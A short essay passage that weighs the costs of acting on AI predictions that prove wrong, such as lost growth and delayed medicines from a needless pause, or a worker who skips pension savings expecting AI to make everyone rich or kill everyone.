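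Slowing down useful technology also does harm. If AI would add half a percentage point a year to economic growth, a two-year pause after a false alarm would leave output about 1 per cent lower than otherwise, until the economy caught up. If the technology would also have led to new medicines, some patients would die waiting for them. A government that believed the alarm might reasonably accept these losses, but it should consider them when deciding.

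Individuals face the same problem. A 25-year-old might expect machines to make everyone rich or kill everyone, and so decide not to pay £5,000 a year into her pension for the next ten years. If either happens, she will not miss the money. If neither happens and investments grow by 4 per cent a year after inflation, she will reach 65 with about £195,000 less than if she had paid in.
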